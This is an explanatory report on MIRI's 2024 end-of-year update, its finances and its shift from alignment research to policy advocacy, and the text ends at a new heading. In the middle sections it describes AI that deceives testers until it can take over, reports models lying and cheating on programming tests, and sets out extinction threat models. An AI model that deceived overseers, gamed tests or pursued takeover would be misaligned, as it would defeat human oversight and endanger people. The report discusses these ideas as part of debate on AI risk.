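# MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update and its turn from alignment research to policy and communications

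## What does the update say, and did its funding forecasts hold?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. He soon began to worry that smarter-than-human AI would be dangerous, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It took its present name in 2013 and became a center of mathematical work on alignment, publishing papers on how an idealized agent should make decisions and how to build an agent that accepts correction from its makers. During its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI (2018) still described itself as a "math/CS research nonprofit".

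Six years later, on December 2, 2024, MIRI (2024) published an end-of-year update, a short report on its status. By then its line of work had changed, and it wanted governments to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Alex Vermeer, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the update, and Gretta Duleba, Rob Bensinger, Jimmy Rintjema and Malo Bourgon helped him outline and draft it. Bensinger also posted it on two discussion sites, LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and the EA Forum, which belongs to the effective altruism movement and draws donors who want measurable good for their money.

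### The post and its readers

Vermeer wrote that MIRI had spent most of its 24 years studying how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. It had since concluded that its own research and the rest of the field's had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Unless governments together suspended frontier AI research, MIRI thought such a catastrophe "extremely likely". It therefore shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilize a response. The update linked to a TED talk and a longer essay for the argument behind these judgments.

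MIRI began to scale back its alignment program in late 2020 and 2021, spent 2021 and 2022 reconsidering its strategy, and began the pivot to policy and communications in 2023. It announced the new strategy in January 2024, eleven months before the update, and continued to support a little alignment research throughout. The copy of the update on MIRI's site now differs slightly from the one on LessWrong. Vermeer originally wrote that MIRI had "a track record" of getting these ideas out into the world, but the site's version makes the more modest claim that MIRI is "well positioned" to do so.

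On current work the post is thin. Vermeer listed new papers from the Technical Governance Team, the MIRI group that studies how limits on AI development could work in practice; a new introductory resource on AI risk; and "a forthcoming book". He did not review the papers the team had already published, and he gave neither the title of the book nor its authors. (It came out in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.)

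On LessWrong, where MIRI also posted the update, one reader had expected a list of the year's output and tried to assemble one from the links. The reader found two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky, and asked whether that was everything. A member of MIRI's communications team said it was not, but conceded that public output for the year had been "quite small". A reader on the EA Forum found it unusual for an end-of-year review to contain "barely any details" of what the organization had done, and asked why donors should pick MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. MIRI's communications staff agreed that the review lacked detail. They wrote that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up": hiring, starting new teams, moving to a larger office, and working on long projects that they were not ready to announce. They added that donors could reasonably wait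 until MIRI made a proper call for funds the following year.

Roko, a user of both forums, also asked what MIRI was currently doing. The staff again answered that the work of changing direction had made 2024 look quiet from outside. They added that MIRI did some work in Washington, within the limits of its tax status as a charity.

A later and fuller account, *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* (Howe, 2025), supports this. It describes a team of two that made three hires by the end of April 2024, missed its planned launch dates for a new website, and left some of its members disappointed with how little they had published. Mitchell Howe was one of those hires, so this is still MIRI's own account, though it is specific and unflattering.

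### Two years of money

The update gives much more detail about finances. MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve so that it can hire and begin long projects without raising the money first. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16M. Its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 had ranged from $5.4M (in 2022) to $7.7M (in 2020). Vermeer projected spending of $5.6M for 2024 and $6.5M to $7M for 2025, with hiring as the main unknown.

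He wrote that the reserves would last "just over two years". Dividing $16M by the 2025 spending forecast gives 2.3 to 2.5 years, but MIRI was growing, so a second year would cost more than the first. If 2025 spending matched the forecast, $9M to $9.5M would remain for 2026, enough for one year on a larger budget with a little left over.

This was better than MIRI had expected. Earlier in 2024 it had expected to be under the two-year line by December, and it had planned a formal fundraiser, its first since 2019. But it spent less than it had budgeted, and its reserves, mostly held in US and foreign stocks and bonds, rose with the market. So it dropped the fundraiser and instead published the update, which made a milder request for donations and asked people who might donate later to get in touch.

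The tax filings that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, collects in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show how unusual the position was.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
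| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

MIRI was relying on donations from a single year, 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it digital tokens that it sold for $15.6M. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M or so from 2025 (MIRI, 2021). Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4.4M more in May 2021. Before these two gifts, MIRI's largest was a grant of about $7.7M from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020.

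By 2024, new contributions covered less than a tenth of spending. The filing for that year also reports that MIRI spent $6.5M, about $0.9M more than Vermeer projected eleven months into the year. Different bookkeeping may explain part of the gap. MIRI's liabilities rose by about $1.1M during 2024, which would be consistent with costs it had recorded but not yet paid. Still, the projection for 2024 appears to have been further off than the one for 2025.

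MIRI had received all its large gifts while it was doing alignment research. Vermeer wrote that MIRI did not know how many of its 2019 funders would also pay for communications and policy work. He thought raising money might be easier now, because the risk of extinction from AI had received more scientific and popular attention and because MIRI's new case, "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it", was simpler to make. It might also be harder, in which case MIRI would have to change its plans drastically and scale back. He forecast MIRI's spending but not its donations.

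### The forecast against the outcome

MIRI's proper call for funds came in December 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1M by the end of that year, just above the top of Vermeer's range, and to have $10M left in reserve. Spending alone would have reduced the $16M to $8.9M, so roughly $1.1M must have come in from gifts and investments. Its budget projections for 2026 had a median of $8M and an upper end of more than $10M. At the median, spending for the two years would total $15.1M. The $16M would have covered that with about six weeks to spare, so "just over two years" was a good estimate.

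MIRI still needed to raise money because its target of two years' reserves moves forward each year. Two years at $8M again came to $16M, and MIRI had $10M, so it set a goal of $6M for its first fundraiser in six years. Of that, $4.4M would come from donors and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, which would match the first $1.6M of donations dollar for dollar. A stretch target of $10M would pay for faster hiring and more experiments. The 2026 budget of about $8M included $3.2M for outreach, $2.3M for research, which by now mostly meant governance, and $2.6M for operations. The book had become a bestseller, but producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in.

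The appeal also revived, on the same forum, the argument the 2024 post had started. One commenter asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and guessed that MIRI kept its work quiet for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. A MIRI employee replied that the institute had made its research private by default years before, but that this was not why such lists were missing. The employee explained that MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying every one. The employee added that some donors are content to fund that, and that those who would rather buy a known product should give MIRI less.

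The commenter objected that other charities, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, change projects just as freely and still have to tell funders which projects worked, how they know, and what each one cost. The employee responded with a personal assessment. The early theoretical work on idealized agents was a "slam dunk", and so was the book. A big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee gave no breakdown of cost by project, because MIRI seldom divides a fixed budget among competing projects. It decides whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the money. An outsider also couldn't learn much about future projects from past ones, because MIRI intended the new ones to be unlike anything it had tried.

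Another commenter argued that six to ten million dollars could instead go to the world's poorest people, to animals in factory farms or to other AI safety groups. The commenter said a request that large called for hard scrutiny, including of whether Yudkowsky, whom MIRI paid about $600,000 a year, understood modern AI well enough to support his conclusions. The pay figure is correct, since ProPublica lists $599,970 for 2024. The employee answered that experts disagree about Yudkowsky's competence, and that plenty of respected ones think he knows enough to be worth hearing.

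The critics were right on the narrow point that MIRI had not shown its work to be cost-effective, as EA Forum readers use the term, and MIRI's employee did not really claim that it had. The employee argued that a funder of long shots should judge the people and the whole record. That is a coherent way to give money away, but it leaves an outsider very little to check, since the employee counted the book as a success without naming any measure by which it might have failed.

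MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4M, with $1.8M from individuals and the full $1.6M match. This was 57% of the goal, but it was also the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser and about as much as all its contributions from 2022 to 2024 combined. Individuals gave about $0.5M before December 25 and $1.3M from then on, including $0.6M on the last day of the year. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of that quarter, and that cryptocurrency holders had been among its more generous supporters in good years.

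About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the funds, and the 195 new donors supplied 38%. So a core of earlier supporters kept giving after MIRI changed its work, and their average gift was about twice that of the new donors. MIRI did not publish how many earlier donors stopped giving. The fundraiser fell $2.6M short even with a matching grant on offer, so it is at best weak evidence that most of them continued.

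Two gifts soon more than covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9M to complete the fundraiser's goal, and shortly afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M. Together they total about seven times what the 350 individuals gave. Moskovitz's fortune is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, and so of the $7.7M grant in 2020. His gift is therefore the best evidence that an old backer of MIRI's alignment research would pay for its policy work. After the change, MIRI still appears to rely on a few very large gifts to fund it for years at a time.

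MIRI reported that, with everything counted, its reserves had roughly tripled. The sums add up to about $26M before any spending in 2026, or more than three years at the median budget. MIRI never needed to make the cutbacks that Vermeer had warned of. In June 2026, Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger wrote in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) that the donations would allow "bigger, bolder plans". In early December 2026, none of the latest posts on MIRI's updates page was about a new fundraiser or large gift.

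## Why did MIRI put policy and communications ahead of alignment research?

Vermeer's December 2024 post explains MIRI's change of direction in a few sentences. Malo Bourgon had made the case for it at length in January 2024, a few months after he became chief executive, in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). His account goes back to a research failure that MIRI admitted in December 2020.

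### A research push fails

In 2017 MIRI began a mostly secret program of alignment research. Developers make modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system does well at its task. But nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do. MIRI hoped to find another basis for AI, one that would let its makers see and direct its thinking.

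In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares thought the field should drop projects too slow to finish before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do roughly any mental work a person can).

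Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for a new one. By Bourgon's account, MIRI continued some older research on a small scale while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It also debated with others in the field, helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and similar groups, and wrote up its background views, which were bleak. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

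The 2020 failure is limited evidence about other approaches, because it concerned only one approach and Soares did not know why that one had failed. MIRI's low opinion of other approaches came instead from its view that most researchers were working near the hard part of the problem rather than on it, or were assuming it away.

### The argument of January 2024

Laid out in steps, Bourgon's case for the new strategy is this:

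1. AI smarter than humans may come soon.
2. Alignment research will not be ready in time.
3. Building such AI anyway would probably mean human extinction.
4. Governments might agree to stop it.
5. MIRI is well placed to make the case to them.

From this he drew three objectives. MIRI's policy work would try to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless people. Its communications work would support this by explaining MIRI's reasoning to a broad audience and widening the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. Research remained an objective, but Bourgon expected it to be a lower priority than the other two.

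If governments would not agree to a halt yet, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

MIRI did not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon wrote that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all mental tasks. But Yudkowsky and Soares thought humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They wanted humanity to first produce smarter people, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to them. Some readers replied that this was decades away, or that a copied mind with superhuman powers could be dangerous too. Yudkowsky and Soares had led MIRI's alignment research, and the fact that they no longer thought present-day researchers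 should be doing it helps explain why it fell so far down the list of priorities.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

### How soon it might come

In fall 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some staff more than they expected. Those staff now found it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no new algorithms.

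Others who work on AI risk now give a similar date. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

AI researchers in general expected a longer wait when MIRI ran its poll. In a survey of 2,778 researchers that same fall, the middle half of estimates for when human work would have an even chance of being fully automated ranged from about 2045 to past 2120. Full automation is a higher bar than AGI, and the answers are now three years old. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), capabilities have since kept improving exponentially, perhaps faster recently as developers use AI to build AI.

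### Whether alignment could be ready

Much of MIRI's case depends on the claim that alignment will come too late. In a comment on Bourgon's post, one defender of MIRI's approach wrote that if they did not believe this, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

MIRI gives its reasons most fully in *The Problem*, from 2025. It argues that training rewards a system for how it behaves, and that developers have no method for giving the system a chosen goal or checking that it has that goal. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI similar stand-ins for what its makers wanted. These would match the intended goal during training, but would stop matching it once the system was smart enough to find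 new ways of satisfying the stand-ins.

MIRI thought testing would not reveal a superintelligence's bad goals, since it would know to behave well until it could take over. Developers would find out whether their method worked only when failure was fatal, so they could not improve it by trial and error. MIRI also did not think a well-funded crash program would help, because too few people could tell a sound proposal from a bad one and the work might take several generations of researchers.

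One reader replied to MIRI that the poor record of a small, like-minded group is weak evidence about the next ten years, because a field can look stuck and then move quickly. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein did without it. The reader guessed that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Another reader, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, said it used to be overconfident about solving alignment quickly and now seemed overconfident about how hard the problem was.

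By 2026 the optimists could also point to the behavior of real systems. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence until he left in 2024, complaining that the company neglected safety. MIRI cites his complaints as evidence that the labs are not serious. He later joined Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that it had not been obvious that alignment would survive heavier use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent models. The first models trained this way were worrying. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. Leike nonetheless thought alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes a similar trend, in which more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

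Clara Collier made a different objection when she reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk Magazine*. She argued that today's systems take in human values from the human writing they learn from, but that MIRI was still telling the same story as in 2008, when Yudkowsky expected AI of a completely different design.

A critic quoted her in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the argument had never depended on the design. He wrote that any system capable enough to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, and even harder if it came out of training and nobody had designed its parts. He added that misbehavior MIRI had long predicted, such as deception and hacking, was now appearing in real models.

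If deception in today's models counts in favor of MIRI's view, a fall in deception should count against it. MIRI can answer that good behavior in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave. That may well be true, but the same reasoning makes bad behavior in a weak system weaker evidence for MIRI's view.

Evan Hubinger, who was a researcher at MIRI in 2020 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares MIRI's worry, even though he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026 a colleague resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Hubinger responded that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it, as The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit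 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Because he was describing his own team's work, his statement is better evidence for MIRI's claim than anything MIRI could say from outside the labs, though he did not call the problem unsolvable.

### Whether it would kill everyone

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would cause human extinction. Its reasoning is that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so the system would treat people as obstacles or use up what they need to live without regard for them. Some optimists counter with the economic law of comparative advantage, which says that even a much abler party can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments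 respond soon and aggressively.

Few people in the field give estimates that high. The 59 who shared their answers in February 2026 put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them said 70% or more. The comparison with MIRI is rough, because they allowed for possible government action and included futures in which people survive but lose control. But the summit drew people who already worked on such risks, and experts in general would probably give lower figures. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within a decade.

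Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if AI took over, the chance of literal human extinction would be around 25%.

The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40% and wants society to try many kinds of safeguard at once. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that hardly anyone can be more than 90% sure a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered in the comments that MIRI's side was closer to relying on a single approach. Collier took a similar position in a response to *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she disputed the claim that current techniques are certain to fail.

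These critics' arguments weaken MIRI's ranking of policy above research more than they weaken the case for policy work itself, since a 10% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to want governments involved. If the risk is nearer 25% than 90%, and technical work can reduce it, there is much less reason to move people off that work. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt thinks the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with both the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety research.

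### Whether governments would listen

Until 2023, MIRI had little hope for a technical solution but thought an international halt would be even harder to achieve. Then ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, got people outside the field talking about AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's site for a week, and it led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. Bourgon wrote that ordinary readers and policymakers had reacted more reasonably than MIRI expected.

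Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, also began to warn about it in public. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. That December, senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to such an outcome.

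All of this is good evidence that powerful people had started to pay attention, but much weaker evidence that they would stop anything. The companies whose heads signed the statement kept building AI.

Readers on the EA Forum and LessWrong doubted that the change would work. An EA Forum reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. A LessWrong reader thought the change had already demoralized young people who might have worked on the problem. Another said they did feel demoralized but intended to carry on, and thought MIRI was right to give up on solutions it believed were out of reach. Nobody gave figures on how many people had quit or stayed away.

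A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter argued that governments would agree to a halt only after a frightening accident, so advocacy might make no difference. In his post, Bourgon partly answered this objection. He thought early work could set precedents and lay foundations for governments to build on after a serious but survivable disaster. This is probably the strongest part of the case for policy work, because it holds even if MIRI fails to persuade governments before a disaster.

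### Whether MIRI was the right group to ask them

Bourgon said little about why a research institute would be good at persuasion, beyond noting the "moderate success" of its efforts so far. One of his senior staff disagreed with the choice, and he included her dissent in a footnote. The footnote names her only as Lisa, but the only Lisa in his acknowledgments is Lisa Thiergart, whom Stewart introduced as the new senior hire managing MIRI's research program.

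Thiergart agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term. She thought that over a longer period, research was what MIRI did better than others, and that it should hire more people for experimental work. She wanted technical arguments, backed by experiments if possible, aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in the labs. She thought these were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected influencing the labs and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

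She became one of the first two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose planned work on safety standards was close to what she had asked for.

Later opinion leaned toward Bourgon's view of what the field as a whole needed. When the organizers of the February 2026 survey asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy were near the top, while technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, with 15% choosing it. This result doesn't settle Thiergart's objection, which was about what MIRI was good at rather than where the field had gaps.

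### The researchers who left

The clearest loss was the Agent Foundations team, which continued MIRI's older mathematical work on idealized agents. This work was separate from the program Soares had declared a failure. MIRI had named a framework by one of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant, among its most interesting public work of 2020.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided on a full separation.

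Abram Demski, one of those who left, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision had also taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to continue the same research, mainly on when a self-modifying AI will preserve the properties that make it safe. But he wanted to do it in the open, because years of secrecy had left him feeling burned out and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research.

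A commenter on the newsletter asked why MIRI would stop supporting research on the problems it wanted solved during a halt, when the halt was meant to provide time for such work. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. This person thought it was good on balance that Agent Foundations work existed, but said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. This commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organization of their own than in one that did not believe in their work.

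MIRI did keep some alignment staff. Max Harms signed a reply to a critic of the 2025 book as an alignment researcher there.

In 2026 the former MIRI researchers Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Jeremy Gillen formed an Agent Foundations team with Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to speed up alignment research through theory, experiments and heavy use of AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution a $160M grant (*Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). That is about twenty times what MIRI spent in 2020, its highest-spending year before the change, though the grant pays for much more than agent foundations.

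If Gillen is typical, the new team does not reject MIRI's reasoning. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he wrote that most technical safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence.

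## What did the communications team plan and produce, and did it change minds?

To slow the AI race, MIRI had to persuade people outside alignment research. Gretta Duleba took on that work when she became its full-time communications manager in September 2023. In May 2024 she set out a communications strategy whose stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, which Bourgon had written about widening.

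### The case for bluntness

Duleba expected ordinary lawmaking to weaken any serious bill, because policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

Duleba's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, because reaching policymakers directly is expensive and some lack the background to check MIRI's claims. She did not expect to convince most recognized AI experts and did not think she needed to. (Thiergart, in her dissent, had wanted MIRI to help build a scientific consensus.) The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers, who were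 MIRI's strongest advocates and, she thought, the only people who could hold its arguments to a high standard.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. They thought a group that wants political influence should build credibility, ask for things that already sound reasonable and avoid seeming weird. She gave three reasons for being candid instead. First, many organizations were already taking the diplomatic route, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so nobody was filling the candid role. Second, audiences were tired of political theater and knew when someone was manipulating them. Third, she thought a softened message could not persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. She accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

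Her first reason should appeal even to people who prefer diplomacy, since a movement has room for both kinds of group. Her last reason depends on MIRI's belief that only a worldwide shutdown will work. Anyone who thinks partial measures would reduce the risk has a good reason to bargain for them, and MIRI itself was asking for a partial measure, the off switch.

MIRI's bluntness made it easy to see where some technical readers disagreed. The first commenter to answer MIRI on LessWrong praised the strategy's honesty but called its forecast wrong, putting the chance of doom this century below 20%. The commenter also complained that MIRI rarely predicted anything people could check before the catastrophe. Others replied that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it, as with the climate in 2100.

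### Rocks, waves and things left to others

Duleba divided MIRI's output into two kinds. "Rock" content, such as books and websites, should stay useful for years, while "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, responds to the news and soon goes out of date. She pictured a newcomer hearing about MIRI on a talk show, looking it up, reading its website or a book, and then following it on social media, where regular posts would keep the subject in mind. Most of this cycle needed work, and she chose to start with three rock projects: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

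She also said the team would not organize protests, although some staff joined them as individuals. It would not build demos of frightening AI abilities, partly because others were doing so and partly because she thought the most worrying abilities could not be shown until it was too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

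### A slow first year

In an April 2025 recap of the team's 2024, Howe explains why so little of this appeared that year. Some problems were mundane, such as difficulties with web developers, but the writing was a harder problem. MIRI was used to technical readers who already knew the subject, and its writers made many false starts trying to be both precise and approachable.

They also disagreed about whom they were writing for. MIRI's senior staff had spent years watching clever people misunderstand its arguments in particular ways. The new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to mainstream audiences, who might struggle with any technical argument. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything.

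Staff settled some of it by talking, including at a retreat in August, and tried to settle the rest by experiment. Joe Rogero, one of the new writers, tried out services for testing messages quickly. Duleba talked at length with people who knew varying amounts about AI risk. Howe reported that this had produced new hypotheses, which still needed testing.

At the end of the year Duleba stepped back to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties. Hiring then stalled. In December 2025 MIRI counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. That leaves about five others, as many as at the start of the year.

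### The website and the introduction

MIRI soft-launched its new website in early 2025, after missing its 2024 target dates. In February it posted *The Problem*, a long statement of its case that AI poses an extinction risk, along with a summary.

*The Problem* is probably the "new introductory resource" that Vermeer promised in December 2024. He did not name the resource, and a reader who asked on the EA Forum for a link in the post did not get one. But when MIRI reposted *The Problem* on LessWrong the following August, it called the piece "a new introduction to AI as an extinction threat" and said it was written independently of the book. That fits Vermeer's list, where the resource and the book were separate items, and *The Problem* first came out about two months after he wrote. The other candidate is the book's online supplement, which appeared in September 2025, but it better matches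 the detailed reference that Duleba planned for readers who wanted more than an introduction.

So MIRI delivered all three of Duleba's projects within about sixteen months, though most of 2024 passed with little to show in public.

### The book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth, and that people can still prevent this. In a July newsletter of the same title (2025), MIRI had called the book its "major attempt" to warn the policy world and the public.

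Shortly before publication, Yudkowsky defended the book's tone in an interview with Semafor (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). Asked about sounding alarmist, he acknowledged that the book might put some people off, but said someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, praised it, as did a retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council. The actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also praised it. These endorsements are some evidence against Duleba's advisers, who had worried that boldness would make MIRI lose its standing with respectable people. But praising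 the book does not commit anyone to the policy it proposes.

MIRI reported that journalists were often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* was subtitled "The scariest book of the year", and its reviewer wrote that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Duleba had wanted readers to address the claim like this instead of discussing its presentation.

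The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) was more guarded. The reviewer noted that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Collier was harder on the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, writing that roughly the first two thirds told a story that Yudkowsky's circle had worked out on blogs and mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008.

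The AI company Mechanize wanted to answer critics who accuse it of helping to destroy the world, but it found no standard version of their argument. In the essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the company settled on the book as the closest thing to one, which is a sign of the book's standing even among opponents. MIRI had therefore put its position into a form that people could attack, which it had not always managed before. It did not do this to make money. The book's writers had said in advance that they would probably never "see a dime", and the book did lose money.

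### From rocks to waves

For 2026 MIRI planned to produce less new content, help other people use what it already had, and respond faster to the news. It then started AI StopWatch, a publication announced in June, in which its writers comment on AI news seven days a week, with a digest and a podcast. They cover jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also listen to it on long-term risk. The team of 2024 could not have produced wave content on this scale. AI StopWatch is also a gentler introduction than the book's title, though MIRI presents it as its writers' honest opinions on a wider range of issues.

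Other people did adapt parts of the book for video. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* retells, with some changes, the book's scenario of an AI called Sable, and the animation channel Rational Animations adapted the tenth chapter. By June 2026 readers could buy the book in seven other languages. The documentary *The AI Doc*, which includes interviews with two MIRI staff, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI had no part in making the film but promoted it, and conceded that the film had not reached a critical mass of viewers.

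MIRI also found spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, though all came from its own leadership. The three appearances Howe highlighted for 2024 were all Yudkowsky's. Those listed in MIRI's June 2026 newsletter were all by Soares or Bourgon, on platforms ranging from Fox News to a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. MIRI softened its refusal to work on protests a little, as the same newsletter gave the time and place of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco and a registration link.

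### What counts as an effect

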